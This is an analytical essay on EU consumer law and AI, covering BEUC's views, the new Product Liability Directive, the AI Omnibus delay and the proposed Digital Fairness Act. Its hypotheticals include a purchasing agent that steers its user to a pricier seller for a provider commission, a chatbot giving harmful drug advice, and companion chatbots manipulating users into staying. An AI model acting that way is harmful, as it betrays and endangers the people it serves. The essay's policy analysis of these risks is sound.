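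BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act a crucial step but warns that it could become a formality. One problem is that Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR often does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman whom an algorithm had judged too unreliable for a phone contract, the EU Court of Justice confirmed that the GDPR includes a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had refused to give her an explanation, partly to protect its trade secrets. The court required it to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied. BEUC wants the same standard for Article 86, so that consumers do not get a worse explanation because a different law applies.

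BEUC also links the right to complain to the right to an explanation. People who do not know why an AI system rejected them cannot tell whether anyone broke the law, so their right to complain is of little use. BEUC therefore wants official guidelines to set out how consumers can request an explanation and then complain if the answer points to a breach. Companies would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would have to give reasons promptly if they refused a request.

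Guidelines cannot do everything BEUC asks of them. They can interpret Article 86, but they cannot turn a right to obtain an explanation into a duty to provide one unasked. BEUC allows for this by suggesting new legislation if guidelines prove insufficient. It also hopes that explanations will reveal biased data or poor testing. But a bank that bought its scoring software may know little about how the supplier trained it, and no company is keen to document its own violations. An explanation is therefore more likely to reveal incorrect information about the customer than a fault in the model.

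When AI harms many people, consumer organisations can enforce the Act through representative actions, because it was added to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive. They can ask a court to stop an infringement or to order compensation for a whole group. BEUC had lobbied for this since 2022, and it suits AI well, because one faulty system can cause the same small loss to thousands of people. But the Directive only provides a procedure for claiming remedies that already exist in EU or national law, and the AI Act itself gives consumers no general right to damages.

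### Liability and the proof of fault

The right to damages has to come from other laws. Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, manufacturers must pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

The directive was poorly suited to AI. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. In a 2021 case cited by the Norwegian Consumer Council, the Court of Justice held that inaccurate information in a newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product. The Austrian daily *Krone* had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction but could not claim compensation from the publisher under the directive.

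The EU replaced its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states must apply the new version to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The new version treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

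This goes partway towards the reversed burden of proof Reyna suggested in 2021, but the claimant must still present enough evidence to trigger a presumption, which the manufacturer can then try to rebut.

The Norwegian Consumer Council complained more broadly that the draft covered only material damage, although most harms from generative AI are not material. The adopted text partly addresses this by including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss.

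The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to claim compensation in such cases under national laws that hold people liable for damage they cause through fault. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

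The Norwegian report argued, and BEUC agreed, that the presumption helped consumers too late in the process. To benefit from it, they first had to prove fault, for example by showing that a developer had neglected the AI Act's rules on data quality. Few consumers have the technical and legal knowledge to do that. The report called for liability without fault and a reversed burden of proof. The case for requiring fault is that a careful company should not have to pay for an error it could not have prevented, especially when the losses are financial and potentially enormous. That is a reason to limit what companies pay for, but fault would still be hard for an outsider to prove.

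In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry associations had argued that the new product liability rules and the AI Act were already sufficient, and that a third law would add cost and legal uncertainty. Their argument is good for physical injuries, which the Product Liability Directive handles better, but weaker for discrimination and financial loss, which that directive doesn't cover. Consumers got neither the Commission's version nor the no-fault version recommended in the Norwegian report, and claims for discrimination and financial loss still depend on 27 national systems.

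### Two consumers

Suppose Marta applies for life insurance, and an AI system adds €15 a month to her premium. Pricing life insurance is a high-risk use, so the AI Act entitles her to know that the insurer used such a system. If the system set the price alone, she can ask for an explanation under the GDPR. If an employee made the final decision using its output, she is more likely to get an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The GDPR right already applies, but the AI Omnibus has delayed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems.

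The insurer may reply that her medical history raised the price. If the history is wrong, she can have it corrected. If the system treated her worse because of her ethnic origin, she can use discrimination law. But if the data are accurate and the insurer may lawfully use them, the explanation gives her no grounds for a claim, because charging more for a higher risk is normally legal.

Getting money back is harder than getting an answer. Marta can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can act against the system, but her complaint will not get her a refund. The Product Liability Directive does not cover her loss of €180 a year because it is purely financial. To recover it, she would need to base her claim on a GDPR breach that caused the loss, unlawful discrimination, or national law. Few people would sue over €180, so a representative action makes more sense if the insurer overcharged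 thousands of customers in the same way, though it would still need one of those legal grounds.

Suppose Tom asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can take two medicines together. It tells him he can, and he ends up in hospital. Article 86 doesn't help him, because no company used a high-risk system to make a decision about him. He can complain under Article 85 only if he has grounds to think the developer broke a rule in the Act, and wrong advice is not in itself a breach.

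The injured user's best claim is under the new Product Liability Directive, if the chatbot reached the market after 9 December 2026. A substantial update after that date may bring an older chatbot under the new rules. His injury counts as damage and the software as a product, and he need not prove that the developer was careless. A record of the conversation would help him show what the chatbot told him.

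The developer would probably cite the horseradish case. Under the new directive's recitals, information is still not a product, so the developer could argue that Tom, like the newspaper's reader, was harmed by bad information. Tom could reply that the newspaper printed one wrong sentence, while the chatbot's design makes it produce dangerous answers, so the software itself is defective. This seems the better argument, but the directive does not settle the point. Tom would also have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect safer answers from a general chatbot, which could be harder if it had told him to ask a doctor.

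If that claim failed, Tom would have to prove fault under national law. He might also have a claim under consumer law if the company had advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice. The AI Liability Directive would probably not have helped him much, because the proposal left compensation for inaccurate information to national law.

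## Reyna on AI Act simplification, AI assistants and the Digital Fairness Act

In February 2025, the Commission gave up on the AI Liability Directive, and political leaders at a summit in Paris talked more about investing in AI than about its risks. Reyna responded on BEUC's blog, arguing that AI needs people's trust to spread, that consumer protection builds this trust, and that a fragmented single market holds Europe back more than regulation does. He also wanted the Commission to enforce consumer law itself, as he had told Armangau and Kroet in an August 2024 interview for Euronews, *New head of consumer group has AI, telco regulations in sights*.

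The EU has since delayed parts of the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, but the Commission has also proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would strengthen consumer law and provide much of the central enforcement Reyna wanted.

### Trust and competitiveness

The best-known argument against Reyna's view comes from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and warned that the burden falls hardest on small companies. But like Reyna, he also blamed barriers between national markets. A start-up that wants to sell across the EU faces both problems, and a count of laws and regulators can't show which one hinders it more.

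Reyna's argument about trust is weaker. Hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT before most of the AI Act applied, although BEUC's own survey had earlier found widespread suspicion of AI. But trust may matter more when mistakes cost money, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may still hesitate to give it their bank card details.

National authorities coordinate their work through the CPC Network, but the Commission cannot fine companies for breaking consumer law. Reyna therefore argued for central enforcement, as in competition law, where the Commission investigates and punishes companies directly. The Commission has similar powers over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and other risks.

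### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The AI Act's rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. But the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. The Commission wanted the rules to start once it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty, so they made these deadlines fixed start dates and kept them in their deal of 7 May 2026.

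Makers of credit-scoring software therefore get 16 more months. The case for a delay was reasonable, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required. But the delay may harm consumers for longer than 16 months. A private company's high-risk system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems.

On other points, the deal was stricter than the proposal. The Commission had wanted to end registration for systems that developers exempt through the high-risk filter, but the deal kept it. BEUC had opposed the filter because it lets developers judge their own systems. Registration is one of the few ways outsiders can find out that a developer has done so.

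The Commission had also wanted to make it easier for developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The deal allows such use only where strictly necessary. Consumers want companies to hold less sensitive data about them, but they also benefit when companies correct bias. A bank can hardly check whether its software treats an ethnic minority worse if it doesn't know which customers belong to one.

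Negotiators also had to decide whether products with their own safety laws should comply with the AI Act as well. They exempted machinery but not toys or medical devices. The Act's coverage of toys remains limited, although BEUC had wanted to widen it. The Commission can add exemptions later by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Manufacturers seeking an exemption will therefore have to persuade the Commission, which is easier than getting a new law passed.

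The deal also added bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Data protection authorities were already investigating such images, as in the Irish inquiry into Grok, but a ban in the AI Act targets the AI system as well as the misuse of personal data.

### From the 2024 review to the Digital Fairness Act

These changes do little about the products that worried Reyna in 2024. He told Armangau and Kroet that lawmakers had to consider how to regulate applications like ChatGPT and "AI-driven consumer assistance". The AI Act mostly leaves these outside its high-risk tier. Reyna pointed instead to a Commission review of consumer law, which he said had followed BEUC's studies and close work with officials. He said the review could lead to a Digital Fairness Act.

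The review, published in October 2024, found that the EU's main consumer directives were still necessary but had gaps. The Commission announced the new law in a consumer policy plan dated 19 November 2025, the same day it proposed to delay the AI Act. It published its proposal for the new law on 11 November 2026.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation. Member states had to write the 2005 directive into national law, which produced 27 versions of the rules. A regulation would apply directly in every member state. This change fits Reyna's complaint about fragmentation. It would also make central enforcement possible, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

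The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this as the more important reason for the change. Under the proposal and a companion law on the CPC Network, the Commission could investigate infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In cross-border cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

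The business groups BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce joined BEUC in 2025 in calling for an update of the CPC enforcement rules, though that doesn't mean they support Commission fines. Central enforcement would leave some problems with chatbots unsolved, because a reform of consumer law does not change the GDPR's one-stop shop, which undid the Italian fine against OpenAI.

Reyna backed the proposal the day before the Commission published it, so his support is for its aims more than its wording. In BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, he called it "a much-needed tool" to give people back control of the time and money they spend online. His examples were subscriptions that are hard to cancel, unclear ticket prices, "low stock" warnings and influencers who hide advertising. He did not mention AI, but several of the proposal's articles would affect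 AI products.

### Chatbots under the proposal

The proposal would settle whether the law on unfair practices covers a companion chatbot that keeps someone talking. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal defines continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. An authority could then act against a chatbot that misleads people into staying, even if they buy nothing.

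Article 10 would forbid traders to design or operate an online interface in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, this wording does not require significant harm, so an authority could act against an app that manipulates many users into each spending a little more. But the article is easier to apply to buttons and menus than to conversation. A company might argue that its chatbot's answers are not part of the interface's design, and the authority would have to reply that generating those answers is how the company operates the interface.

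Researchers at the DSA Observatory (2026) had recommended a broader approach six months earlier. They wanted the law to cover every influence, design and interaction that people encounter online, and to treat the exploitation of digital asymmetry as a breach of a trader's duty of care. This would cover conversation more clearly, but it would have the same problem as BEUC's own proposals, which did not specify how much influence is too much. The Commission kept the old general rules and added nearly 20 more specific duties.

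One of these is about addictive design. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to provide a way to turn them off. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves users to turn the features off themselves. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) recounts that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience of the services.

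She compares the result to cookie banners, where companies made refusal tiresome and people then blamed the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred features that users must turn on themselves. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample, and this figure leaves out anyone who opposed EU action. Her argument holds up without the figure, because people who already feel unable to put a chatbot down are the least likely to look for the setting that would help them.

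The proposal expands the grounds for vulnerability beyond existing ones, such as age, to include misfortunes and circumstances serious enough to impair someone's judgement. It would be much more likely to protect the recently widowed customer, whom the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability probably doesn't cover.

The change has critics on both sides. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can also make people easier to exploit, and a court might not find these serious enough. The technology companies' trade association CCIA Europe argues in a press release, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), that the definition is vague and could force services to monitor users for signs of addiction or financial distress.

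That would be a perverse result for a consumer law. The proposal partly guards against it, since its articles on personalised advertising and pricing do not require traders to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. But companies would still have to judge which vulnerabilities they could reasonably foresee, and the association is right that they need clearer guidance. The problem is most acute for companion chatbots, because users may volunteer that they are lonely or grieving.

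The proposal does less about personalised pricing, which Reyna criticised in 2019. It would ban prices based on profiling only where they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A seller could still charge other customers the most they would pay, as long as it disclosed that the price was personalised.

### Agents that buy things

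Besides recommending a product, an AI agent can choose a seller, accept the terms and pay. The Brussels think tank CERRE, whose funders include technology companies and regulators, had called this kind of commerce a "blind spot" in the debate on consumer law, but the Commission's proposal now has two articles on it.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act's rules on agents apply to software that can make decisions and take legally binding actions without human intervention, according to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* by the Czech technology journalist Radan Dolejš. The definition is separate from the AI Act's, so it can cover software that isn't high-risk or doesn't even count as AI. The law firm Bristows thinks it could cover simple tools that follow fixed rules, which might include a printer that orders its own ink. An agent would be covered even if its user approved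 every purchase.

A company that offers such an agent would have to give consumers clear controls. Before using it for the first time, they would have to choose how much freedom it has:

- The agent asks before every contract.
- The agent asks only about some contracts, according to limits the user sets, such as a maximum price.
- The agent concludes contracts without asking.

Users could change their choice at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show basic information such as the price and the seller's identity.

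Suppose Lena tells her agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes without checking with her first, as long as they cost €100 or less. It buys them for €95, although another shop sells the same pair for €80. The agent has stayed within her limit, but she has paid €15 more than she needed to and may never find out. If the first shop pays the agent's provider a commission, the provider has a reason to let this happen often.

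The proposal includes a disclosure duty meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents", which appear to work for the buyer while serving someone else. Disclosure may not help Lena much, because she used an agent to avoid studying offers, and disclosure made little difference in the OECD experiment on personalised prices. A duty to act in the buyer's interest would protect her better but would be harder to enforce. The more expensive shop might deliver sooner or accept returns more readily, and someone would have to decide which of these mattered to her.

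Lena may also have to pay for the agent's mistakes. If it orders the wrong size, she can usually cancel within 14 days under existing EU law. If it buys concert tickets for the wrong date, she normally can't, because that right doesn't cover tickets for events on a fixed date. She would then have to argue that the contract doesn't bind her or that the agent's provider should pay. Product liability law doesn't cover purely financial losses. Choosing how much freedom to give the agent doesn't settle who pays for its errors, and the provider could even use her choice as evidence that she had accepted the risk.

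Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, is more positive. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, he welcomes the rules as a way to keep consumers in control of automated purchases and thinks they fill a gap left by the AI Act and the DSA. He knows the subject well but is not a neutral judge of these articles, because the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work on AI agents.

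### Whether existing law is enough

CCIA Europe argues that the EU should enforce its existing laws before adding more. The DSA, the GDPR and the Consumer Rights Directive already deal with deceptive design, addictive features and personalised advertising, but authorities have yet to enforce them consistently. The association also expects data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities to pursue the same chatbots and agents under different laws.

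BEUC replies that the DSA and the AI Act are limited in scope, and that the older law on unfair practices, which serves as their safety net, needed reworking. BEUC has the better argument on scope. The DSA's rule on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers. A shop that sells its own goods through a chatbot is not such a platform, but Article 10 would apply to it, as it would to any trader with an online interface.

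CCIA Europe has a stronger case where the conduct is already illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants tougher rules, accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design. She thinks the law has failed because authorities must prove in each case that a practice is unfair. The proposal would make enforcement easier by banning ten deceptive designs in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people change their minds.

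A fixed list also makes it easier to ban something harmless. CCIA Europe warns that the ban on repeated prompts could apply to reminders to turn on two-step login, which protect users. Lawmakers could fix this with an exception for security messages. The overlap between authorities is harder to fix because, although laws such as the DSA take precedence where they overlap with the proposal, companies and authorities would still have to work out where the overlap begins.

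BEUC also cites a study the Commission published in 2022, which found at least one manipulative design on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. This partly answers the complaint that the theory of digital asymmetry describes what firms could do, not what they do. But a single misleading button is enough for a website to count, so the figure does not measure how much people lose. The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but it is assessing its own law, and the estimate includes the value of people's time, which is hard to price. Neither figure isolates the harm done by AI.

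### Where the proposal stands

As of early December 2026, the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council must each settle their position before they can negotiate a final text, and either could strengthen, weaken or remove the rules on agents. The Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Busch and colleagues' collection cites a timetable under which the whole Act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest. Twelve months is short for a law that would make companies redesign interfaces across the consumer internet, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, so the start date may also be negotiated.
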